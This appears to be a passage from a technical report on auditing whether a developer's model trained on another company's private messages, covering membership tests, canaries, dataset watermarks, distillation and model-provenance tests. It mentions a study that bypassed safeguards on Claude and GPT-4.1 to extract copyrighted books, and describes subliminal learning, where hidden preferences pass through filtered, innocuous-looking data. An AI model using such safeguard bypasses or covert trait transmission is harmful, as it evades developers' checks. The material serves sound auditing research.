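The third premise depends on who is doing the test. B knows its own data and procedure, and a regulator might be able to make it retrain. If B had used the messages only for fine-tuning, it could repeat that stage without them at a small fraction of the cost of the whole model. The OLMo experiment shows that a later stage of pre-training can also be repeated this way when the recipe is public. Even with a good reference model, however, the test in that experiment missed most documents that had appeared once. The argument is therefore strongest against an outsider who accuses the developer of a secret model, and an author or a user of A's network is usually in that position.

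*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) responds to the fourth premise by pointing out that ordinary data already contains random strings, such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and the hashes that programmers use to identify files. An auditor who knows how a string was generated can produce any number of equally likely alternatives, even years after training.

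One test compares each real string with 127 generated alternatives by having the model rank all 128. A real string the model had never seen would have a 1 in 128 chance of ranking first, and over many such strings the ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. In trials on open models with known training data, the test used 100 strings from each part of the data. It identified every part the developers had used and did not flag any they hadn't.

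This method works well for data with enough such strings, as long as the auditor generates the alternatives correctly. It produced false positives when the researchers deliberately got details such as upper and lower case wrong. A string may also have been copied elsewhere. If a shortened link in one of A's messages were also on a hundred public websites, its high rank would show only that B's data included one of those copies. Random message numbers would be much better evidence if they left A's servers only in the export and B didn't delete them.

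In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues try to correct for differences between used and unused text. They train a classifier to estimate how much each unused item resembles the used ones, and give the closest matches more weight. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from Trump's second term as the unused set. The correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with unused Biden titles.

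The correction works only if the two sets overlap enough to contain close matches. It also gives an average for a whole population of texts, because nobody can observe the same model both with and without a given item. It can keep an auditor from overrating a test, but it can't provide the false positive rate for one message, which Zhang and colleagues ask for.

### Extracting memorised text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text. In the standard method, the tester gives the model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

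Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof if the text is long and hard to guess. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For example, if one of A's messages ends with a random eight-digit booking code, there are 100 million possible codes. If an auditor tries 100 prompts and one produces the right code, the chance of a coincidence is about one in a million.

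Cooper and co-authors found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised certain books so thoroughly that it could reproduce them almost in full from a short opening passage. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the start of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only long passages that closely matched the original.

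Researchers recovered 77 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 percent from Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. They did have to bypass safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced 96 percent of the book, and for GPT-4.1, which reproduced 4 percent before refusing to continue. These were the most successful runs. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10 percent.

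These results probably don't carry over to a private message that appeared once in B's training data, because a famous book has been quoted and copied all over the internet. Failing to extract a message is also poor evidence that B didn't use it. Hayes and colleagues looked at 713 training samples that LiRA had correctly placed among its top 1,000 and could not extract any with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

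A model can also complete text that was never in its training data. Almost any model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". A model may also copy the answer from the prompt, or put together a standard phrase it learned from many other documents. "Thanks so much, see you" has only a few likely endings, so a correct completion doesn't show that the model was trained on that particular text. A summary is even weaker evidence. Some authors sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that it could have learned enough from Wikipedia and other pages about the books.

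A's messages average 30 tokens, shorter than the 50-token continuation in the standard method, so an auditor would do better to choose the longest and most unusual ones. They would also have to turn off any feature that lets B's chatbot search A's live database.

### Testing for company A's file

The text that is easiest to detect in a model is often the least useful for tracing a transfer. Suppose a joke posted publicly on A's network went viral and appears on eight of the web pages that B scraped. A test would have a good chance of detecting the joke, but the result would be very weak evidence that B got it from A, because B could have got it from any of those pages. A private message probably appears in B's data only once, so a test would usually miss it. If the test did detect it, though, there would be far fewer explanations other than a transfer from A.

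The auditor's best option is to pool the private messages and compare them with others that A didn't export. If A chose its million messages at random from everything sent between January and June 2025, the remaining messages from those months would make an excellent comparison set because they would cover the same events and use the same slang. If B had also trained on public posts from A's network, both sets would become more predictable by about the same amount. The Harry Potter problem would be smaller, since people rarely write web pages about other people's private messages. The auditor should still remove chain messages and jokes that many users forwarded.

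If A exported every message from those six months, the comparison messages would have to come from other months. Differences in season, news and slang could then be mistaken for evidence of training. Whether or not A exported every message, only A can supply the comparison messages, and it may not want the test to succeed. The auditor should also run the test on a copy of the model that B can't monitor, because submitting the messages through B's ordinary service would give them to B.

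Suppose all of this goes well, and the test detects training 80 percent of the time with a false positive rate of 5 percent. If the auditor initially put the chance that B trained on the file at 50 percent, a positive result would raise it to about 94 percent and a negative result would lower it to about 17 percent. If B trained on only a small part of the file, the test would detect it less often, so a negative result should lower the auditor's estimate by less.

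A positive result would be good evidence of presence, and also of source if the messages had existed only on A's network. It would not establish the route, because the weights would be much the same however the file reached B. The result could also be positive if B had received only a checkpoint that A had trained on the messages. The auditor would need a different test to find out whether one model derives from the other. The weights also cannot show what A's users agreed to.

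The exact wording of the data can sometimes help show how it reached B. In an exploratory comparison, Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX source of scientific papers (the code used to produce them) and then tested with text taken from the PDFs. The effect was only about a third as large as when they tested with the LaTeX. If A's export software replaced every name with a code like "USER_17", an auditor could test the messages both with the codes and with the original names. A stronger trace for the coded version, measured against unexported messages treated in the same way, would suggest that B's copy came from the export and not from users' phones, though someone could still have stolen the export before it reached B.

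## Marks planted in data before it is shared

A data holder can avoid the problem of unknown false positive rates by planting a randomly chosen mark in the data before sharing it. If company A does this with the message file, an auditor can use the marks A could have chosen but didn't as the comparison, so the auditor doesn't need to know how company B's model would have behaved without the file.

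Researchers call such a mark a canary. Carlini and co-authors used canaries in 2019 to measure how much language models memorise. Their method, Secret Sharer, adds some random strings to the training data and withholds others for comparison, as *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains.

### The rank test

Suppose A's staff invent a message, "The code for the storage locker is", and list 1,000 random numbers that could complete it. They pick one number at random and add the message with that number to the export. The auditor then measures the loss of B's model on all 1,000 versions and ranks the versions from lowest loss to highest. If B trained the model on the planted version, that version should rank at or near the top.

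If B didn't, the planted version has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general form, and the argument is short:

1. Take any model that never trained on the planted message. Its losses put the 1,000 versions in some order, which may be far from random. The model might strongly prefer numbers that look like years, for example.
2. Only one version can be at the top of that order.
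3. A drew the planted version by lot, and the draw had no effect on the model. Each version was therefore equally likely to be the planted one, including the version at the top.

With N candidates, and a rule that reports training if the planted one ranks k-th or better, the same reasoning gives:

false positive rate ≤ k / N

This holds regardless of what other data B used or how it trained the model. But the draw must be fair, and the planted text must not reach B's data by another route. If the message circulated on A's network and someone quoted it on a forum, B's model could learn it without the file. A can prevent this by adding the message only to the exported copy. A could also cheat by running the test first and then claiming that the top-ranked version was its mark. To rule that out, A could give the auditor a commitment before delivery, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint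 that fixes the list and the draw without revealing them.

A test with a low false positive rate can still miss many models that trained on the mark. Suppose the auditor puts the chance that B trained on the file at 50 percent, and that a model trained on the file has a 50 percent chance of ranking the mark first. A first-place rank would raise the auditor's estimate to 99.8 percent, but any other rank would lower it only to 33 percent if the auditor ignores the exact rank.

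### How many copies a model has to see

Mapmakers have added fictitious streets to maps, and dictionary editors have invented entries, to catch copiers. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to books. They generated "traps" of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each one into a single out-of-copyright book, between 1 and 1,000 times. Their partners then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. For each length and number of copies, the researchers compared 500 traps in the training data with 500 unused ones made in the same way. The table gives the AUC of their best test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

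| Trap length | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The model was trained on the traps twice, so each appeared in training about twice as often as the table suggests. Among the longest and most repeated traps, unusual wording raised the AUC from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

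Larger models seem to need fewer copies. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, for file hashes that occur naturally in its training data. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable at a false positive rate below 5 percent. Some of the longest, at 128 characters, were very clearly detectable after as few as 12 occurrences. But two long hashes repeated many times within a single document were only weakly detectable.

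In smaller experiments with planted strings, the same researchers found that marks become harder to detect as the training data grows and easier to detect as the model grows. This could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, since BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on roughly an eighth as much text. The results suggest that A should use a long mark and repeat it in a hundred or more different messages. A 30-token mark, the length of an average message, would probably be too short unless B used the file for fine-tuning.

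Training with differential privacy would defeat a single mark almost completely. The method limits how much any one item can affect the model, by an amount that depends on a number ε. No membership test can then have a true positive rate more than e^ε times its false positive rate. With ε = 1, a mark planted once would rank first among 1,000 at most about 0.27% of the time, compared with 0.1% if B had never used it.

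### Combining several marks

A can plant several marks and draw each from its own list. If B trained on none of them, their ranks are independent because A drew each one separately. *RepoMark* (2025), a method for marking computer code, adds up the ranks of the marks in different files. An unused mark is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m, so its average rank is (m + 1) / 2.

If 20 marks were not used in training, and each is ranked among 1,000 candidates, their average rank should be about 500, give or take 65. An average of 350 or lower would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so it would suggest that the marks were used even if no single mark ranked near first.

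Another standard method, Fisher's, combines p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model hadn't trained on the marked data. In the rank test, it is the rank divided by the number of candidates. For three marks whose p-values have the product P, the combined p-value is:

P × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln P

If the marks rank 20th, 50th and 100th out of 1,000, their p-values are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. The product is 0.0001, L is 9.2, and the combined p-value is about 0.005. A must choose the marks and the method in advance, because otherwise it could keep trying combinations until one looked convincing.

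### Rephrased copies

A planted string can look out of place, and it marks only the messages that contain it. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a method that marks every item by rewording it. A language model rewrites each item several times, using a different secret key each time to favour certain words. The data holder releases one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. If a model later predicts the released versions consistently better than the private ones, it has probably trained on them.

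The researchers tested the method by continuing to train Pythia 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 6.7 billion tokens that included reworded questions from four benchmarks. Each benchmark's questions made up less than 0.001 percent of the tokens, and each question appeared only once. The test detected all four benchmarks, with p-values between 0.0000066 and 0.0007, while ordinary membership tests on single questions did no better than guessing. About 600 questions were enough for p-values near 0.001.

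A's file would make up a similar share of a pre-training run the size of Olmo 3's as the marked data did in the experiment, and it has far more items. But that run is almost a thousand times as long as the experiment's. The signal weakened as the researchers added more text, although it changed little between 4 and 6 billion tokens. The experiment doesn't show how strong the signal would be at 6 trillion.

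The test also has a statistical weakness, because the researchers made only one random choice for each benchmark. A model that happened to favour the same words as the chosen key might prefer every released question, even if it had not trained on them. The researchers checked for this by rewording other questions with the same keys and found no false detections. A could avoid the issue by making two versions of each message and tossing a coin each time to decide which one to deliver. If B trained on neither version, its model should prefer the delivered one about half the time. If the model preferred the delivered version in 50,500 of 100,000 messages, the p-value would be about 0.0008.

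Marking only part of a file saves work but quickly weakens the test. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) evaluated a similar method, which releases one of two altered copies at random. The method detected training every time when 1 percent of the dataset was marked, but only 20 percent of the time when 0.1 percent was.

Rewording also changes what people wrote. Rastogi and colleagues showed researchers reworded versions of the abstracts of their own papers. The researchers preferred or accepted 28 of the 40 and wanted edits to the other 12. Rewording might do more damage to private messages full of slang.

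### Watermarked text

The STAMP test requires token probabilities, which B's chatbot may not provide. An auditor can instead look for a signal in the text the model writes. Some text generators add a watermark by using a secret key and the last few tokens to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then choosing green ones slightly more often. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of this preference for green tokens.

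If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 2,500 green ones. If the tokens were independent, a count of 2,700 or more would happen by chance about two times in a million.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 million tokens of questions and answers, making three passes over the data. They varied the share of watermarked text and the tester's access.

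| What the tester has | Watermarked share | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and the marked text | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The model's written answers and the marked text | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The model's weights only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| The model's written answers only | about 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

A would have the marked text, so 1 percent might be enough, or about 4,700 messages in a fine-tuning set of this size. In pre-training, the file's share would be about 2,000 times smaller than 1 percent, and these experiments covered only fine-tuning. A second round of fine-tuning on unmarked text weakened the signal from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ but did not remove it.

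The p-value is easy to miscalculate. Sander and colleagues gave watermarked prompts to a model that had never trained on watermarked text. Even when they counted each sequence of tokens in its answers only once, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, because a model can repeat watermarked sequences from its prompt. They solved the problem by leaving out tokens whose preceding few tokens had already appeared together in the prompt.

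In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reworded existing datasets to embed a watermark, as A would need to do. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and scored only the tokens where the choice of word was most uncertain. The test detected all four of the main datasets in every model, although some results for one model were only just significant. In twelve checks on models without marked training data, the lowest p-value was 0.10, but five rounded to 1.00. Accurate p-values from such checks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the extremely small p-values for the marked datasets probably shouldn't be taken literally.

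The rank test is safer because it does not depend on the formula for the p-value being right. If A drew its key at random from a set of 1,000, the auditor could score the same answers with all 1,000 keys and see where A's key ranks. If the model had not trained on text marked with A's key, that key would come first only once in 1,000 times, as long as the prompts contained no marked text.

Smaller edits may work too. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. Using only generated text, their test detected fine-tuning at p-values below 0.01, and it still worked when marked data made up less than 5 percent of the fine-tuning tokens.

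### A different mark for each recipient

To trace the route, A can mark each recipient's copy differently. Suppose A gives the million messages to B, to a contractor that prepares training data, and to a licensee that does market research. It draws a separate mark for each copy from a list of 1,000 candidates. An auditor later tests B's model for all three marks and gets these invented results:

| Copy | Rank of its mark | p-value | Corrected for three tests |
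|---|---|---|---|
| Company B's | 412 | 0.412 | 1 |
| Contractor's | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Licensee's | 733 | 0.733 | 1 |

The correction multiplies each p-value by three, up to a maximum of 1, because three tests give three chances of a false alarm. Even if B had trained on none of the copies, at least one mark would rank first with probability 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 percent. To keep the overall false positive rate below 1 percent, the auditor should report a mark only if it ranks in the top three. For an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, A would need at least 30,000 candidates per mark, which would require more queries to the model but no more planted text.

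Suppose the auditor had started with four equally likely explanations: B used no copy, its own copy, the contractor's copy or the licensee's copy. Suppose also that a model ranks a mark first 60 percent of the time if it trained on that mark. The results in the table would then raise the probability that B used the contractor's copy from 25 to 99.7 percent. If no mark had ranked first, the probability that B used no copy would have risen only from 25 to about 45 percent.

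B's staff could be telling the truth when they say they never trained on the file that A sent them. The mark identifies the contractor's copy, but the contractor may have delivered it to B, sold it to a broker or lost it in a breach. A could also have framed the contractor by sending B the contractor's copy. An independent party should therefore choose the marks and record who received each one. This would not settle whether a mark survives distillation, where B trains on another model's outputs.

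TRACE came close to testing this by fine-tuning one model on a medical dataset and a mathematics dataset, each marked with its own key. Each key detected its own dataset (p ≤ 10⁻⁴⁴) but not the other (p = 1.0). A, however, would be sending out copies of the same dataset. STAMP's results are encouraging because the model could distinguish the released version of an item from private versions of the same item. Wei and colleagues also found that random strings from several data holders hardly interfered with each other, while marks that swapped letters for lookalike characters did.

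If B merged two copies, it might keep some marked passages from each. Fingerprinting codes can deal with this. The following example, from *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022), has four recipients and nine places in the data where the holder can choose between two versions, 0 and 1:

| Recipient | Versions |
|---|---|
| First | 111-111-111 |
| Second | 000-111-111 |
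| Third | 000-000-111 |
| Fourth | 000-000-000 |

If a leaked copy reads 001-011-111, the rule is to accuse the owner of the first block with mostly 1s, which here is the second recipient. Only that recipient's copy changes between the first and second blocks, so the others could not easily have produced the jump from mostly 0s to mostly 1s unless they knew which places belonged to which block. With a model, the auditor would have to estimate each digit statistically, so A would need far more than nine places.

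B could make tracing easier by using WASA, a framework that trains a model to link each data provider's text to that provider's own watermark (*Large Language Model Sourcing*, 2025). However, a developer that wanted to hide a transfer would have no reason to use it.

### How marks get lost

A has to plant its marks before it shares the file. If A shared the file last year, marking its own copy today would reveal nothing about B's existing models.

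Ordinary data cleaning can accidentally weaken marks. Most developers remove duplicate documents, which doesn't affect a trap repeated inside one book. But if a developer treats each of A's messages as a separate document, a hundred identical planted messages would be reduced to one. A could instead put the same random string into a hundred different messages, although a developer that also removes repeated passages might delete the repeated strings. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies traps whose copies differ slightly, partly to get around this problem.

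Quality filters may discard text that looks random. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes using plausible invented facts as marks instead, and these survived filtering in its experiments. The experiments used small models or continued training larger ones, so the results may not carry over to a large model trained from scratch. Rewriting the data would probably also weaken marks that depend on exact wording. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* acknowledges that an informed and motivated developer could remove traps. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that B didn't use the file.

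### Who would plant them

The greatest difficulty is that A may have no motive to mark the data it sends B. A publisher that licenses articles to outsiders wants to know if they break the terms. But A and B have the same owner, which may have ordered the transfer and would gain nothing by making it traceable. Even if A marked the copies for its contractor and licensee, it could send B an unmarked copy.

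A regulator or a group of users could also plant marks in A's network without A's help. They could open test accounts and use them to exchange private messages containing a random string. If B's model later ranked that string first, the messages would almost certainly have reached B or another company whose data or model B used. This could help check promises not to train on private messages. However, every copy that A exported would contain the same string, so it would be evidence that the data was present and came from A, but not of the route it took.

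Many of the planted messages might also never leave A. If A exported one message in a thousand, chosen at random, the regulator would have to send about 90,000 to get 90 of them into the file. That many similar messages might attract attention.

A rightsholder has more control over its own material. A news publisher could give A one marked version of its articles, put another on its website and send a third to other licensees. If B's model showed traces of A's version, the publisher would have evidence that its articles reached B through A, but not that the private messages did.

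For the messages themselves, the best option is probably an escrow agent, an independent firm that receives A's export, marks a copy for each recipient and keeps the keys. This works only if every transfer has to go through the agent. A regulator could make that a condition of allowing a group to share data, but neither the EU's training summary nor California's AB 2013 requires marks. Wei and colleagues also mention a public trust that would manage openly available data and could use marks to check whether models had trained on it.

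Marks are in use, but the clearest examples differ from A's situation. Researchers put traps in the training data of CroissantLLM, a publicly available model, as an experiment. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the watermark that the TRACE researchers used, is in production systems, where it is used to identify AI-generated text. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, still describes methods for marking language-model datasets as "emerging". Private use is hard to estimate because a data holder that relies on hidden marks has good reason not to announce them.

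## Data that arrives through another company's model

Company B's model can carry traces of company A's messages even if B never receives them. A could train its own model on the messages, then give B either that model or text written with it. This can happen in three ways:

- Fine-tuning a checkpoint. A gives B a checkpoint of its model, and B continues training from it.
- Distillation. B trains its model (the student) to imitate A's model (the teacher). In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. In hard distillation, it trains only on text that the teacher generates, which is all that most chatbots provide.
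- Synthetic data from an unreleased model. A generates conversations with a model that nobody outside the group has seen, and B adds them to its training data. Technically this is hard distillation, but outsiders can't query the teacher and may not know that it exists.

### How much of the text passes through

A checkpoint keeps much of what its model memorised. In the OLMo experiment described earlier, fine-tuning the model into a chatbot removed only 11 percent of the remaining effect of the test documents. So if B starts from A's checkpoint, an auditor can test B's model for the messages much as they would test A's.

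Distillation passes on much less. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large teacher on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and one by soft distillation from the teacher. They measured memorisation with the standard 50-token extraction test. The table shows how many passages in every 10,000 each model memorised.

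| Model family | Teacher | Small model, ordinary training | Small model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| OLMo 2 | 890 | 40 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 | 345 | 86 | 26 |

In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinarily trained small model had not. The distilled model reproduced only 18 of them, or 0.9 percent. Both other models had also memorised nearly all the passages that the distilled model memorised, and these tended to be unusually predictable. A student of A's model would therefore be more likely to repeat a standard birthday greeting than a booking code, and the greeting would be almost useless as evidence.

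Hard distillation passed on 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. That comparison is more relevant to B, but the researchers distilled the student on the teacher's own dataset, whereas B would see a message only if A's model wrote it out. B's model might therefore memorise even less. However, Borkar and colleagues cite a 2025 study of machine translation in which students usually inherited what their teachers had memorised.

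If A's model writes out real messages, the best place to look for them is the synthetic text. Suppose the model generates 10 million conversations for B and repeats a real message in one out of every 100,000. B's training data would contain 100 of A's messages word for word. An auditor with access to both companies' files could find them with an ordinary text search, which is far more reliable than any test of B's finished model.

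Weaker traces can survive even if no message is repeated. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that membership inference could succeed on a teacher's private data even when nobody had queried the teacher on it. Querying the teacher on other inputs was enough if the private data had strongly influenced its predictions on them. The tests worked best when the student's and teacher's data were similar. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) experimented on language models and found that the tests were about as accurate overall on students as on teachers.

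If B trained on the output of a model that A had trained on the messages, a test of B's model might come back positive for the messages even though B had never held them. The auditor would have good reason to suspect a connection to A, but would need B's records to find out whether B had used a file, a checkpoint or synthetic text from A.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Distillation can also pass on traits that are not apparent in the text. Cloud and co-authors, who published the finding in *Nature* in 2026, call this subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has four steps:

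1. Instruct a model to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers.
4. Ask this copy for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on numbers from a model without the instruction.

The first copy often acquires the preference, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. After the open model Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, about 78 percent of its answers named Trump, compared with 0.06 percent for the control copy. A simple classifier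 could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (an AUC of 0.53 in a test of a preference for pandas), so reading the data would probably not have revealed the preference.

The effect varies a great deal. It was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B, and some animals became less popular after a model was trained on numbers from another model that favored them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. In one setting, Qwen mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 50 percent with the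 system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt.

A common base model seems to matter too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that most of Cloud and co-authors' attempts to pass traits between different models failed, but that later researchers succeeded using ordinary language instead of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports transmission through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, though it was strong for only two of the five animal preferences tested.

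These experiments suggest a limit to filtering. If B removed every mention of private life from the text that A's model generated, that would probably remove the messages' contents, but B's model might still pick up some of the tone or opinions that A's model had learned from the messages. The experiments concern general preferences, however, and give no reason to think that a list of numbers could transmit someone's address.

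### Testing whether one model comes from another

An auditor who suspects that B built on A's model can test whether the two models are related. The best test depends on whether the auditor has the models' weights, only their answers, or a record of how A trained its model.

An auditor who has both models' weights can use the test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Their order is arbitrary, because training starts from random weights and anyone can rearrange the units without changing the model's answers. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If B started from A's checkpoint, the first unit will usually pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If the models started from separate random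 weights, the pairing will be random. Even with ten units, the chance of them all pairing in order would then be 1 in 3.6 million.

The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values at the lower limit of the computer's number format. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after starting from its base model. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Because the p-values are exact, an auditor can set the false positive rate in advance.

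B could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which wouldn't affect performance. A second version compensates for shuffling and also works on models of different designs. It again detected all the related pairs, and its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as valid p-values should be, but its false positive rate is unproven. Neither version is meant to detect distillation, because a student that starts from its own random weights counts as independent, even if it learned everything from the teacher.

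An auditor who can see only the models' answers can compare how often the models agree. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), the tester gives both models short random prompts and records each one's most likely next token. The tester also runs the prompts on unrelated control models, because any two language models will agree sometimes. If B's model agrees with A's on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be chance.

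The researchers tried this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones (its recall). The results depend heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls for a varied set of models, precision fell below 10 percent. More prompts also reduced precision, because they revealed small similarities between unrelated models. The method could therefore wrongly link two chatbots trained on similar social media posts. The researchers did not test it against developers who deliberately disguise a model's origin.

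*Stemma* (2026) presents a newer test that also needs only text from the suspected model, but requires the source model's token probabilities. The test, too, assumes that nobody is trying to evade it.

Records of A's training allow a test with much better control of false positives. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that models remember recent training data better than older data. Most developers shuffle their data before training, so an unrelated model has no reason to find the later documents more predictable. The auditor measures how well B's model predicts a sample of n documents from A's training data, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between those predictions and the documents' positions in A's run. For small correlations, the test statistic is approximately:

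t ≈ ρ × √n

With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 documents gives t = 1, which would often happen by chance. A million documents give t = 10, which would happen by chance less than once in 10²² tests. The researchers tried the method on 41 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of roughly 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so fine-tuning a model to evade the test can also damage it.

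The same test revealed an apparent error in a developer's documentation. Pythia-2.8b-deduped is supposed to have been trained on a dataset without duplicates, but it matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

| Test | What the auditor needs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of both models | All 69 related pairs found; exact false positive rate if nobody has shuffled the units |
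| Answers (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from both models and from suitable controls | 90 to 95% precision, 80 to 90% recall |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The order of some of A's training data; token probabilities from B's model, or estimates from its answers | p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for 35 of 41 models; exact false positive rate |

If the auditor can't query B's model and has only text that someone generated with it, the training-order test needs several hundred thousand tokens or more. A variant needs only a few hundred tokens, but the auditor has to repeat the last part of A's training several times with the data in a different order.

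The training-order test would not require A to reveal any messages. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. However, A and B may both have started from the same public model, such as Llama. All three tests could then indicate a relationship even if nothing had passed between the companies. To rule this out, the auditor could use the order of A's own fine-tuning data, which was not used to train the public model.

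Even a clear link between the models would not show that the messages influenced B's model. The auditor would also have to establish that A trained its model on the messages before B received the checkpoint or the text.

### Cursor, Moonshot and the copying of Claude

People have discovered some of these relationships without statistical tests. In March 2026, Cursor launched the coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer worked this out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy server and finding the model's identifier in a request.

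Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the base. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI in "an authorized commercial partnership". Permission was therefore not in dispute, but customers had been unable to tell whose training data had gone into the product.

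By Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as the base model had needed, well above the European Commission's indicative threshold of one third. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model on the EU market, Cursor would have to provide a summary of only the data it added, and readers would have to look to Moonshot for the rest. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch, so this division may change with the next version.

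Moonshot has itself been accused of distillation. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

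Anthropic described several kinds of evidence from its own systems. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, and details of the requests from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts switched nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's post includes no response from the three companies. It also omits the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

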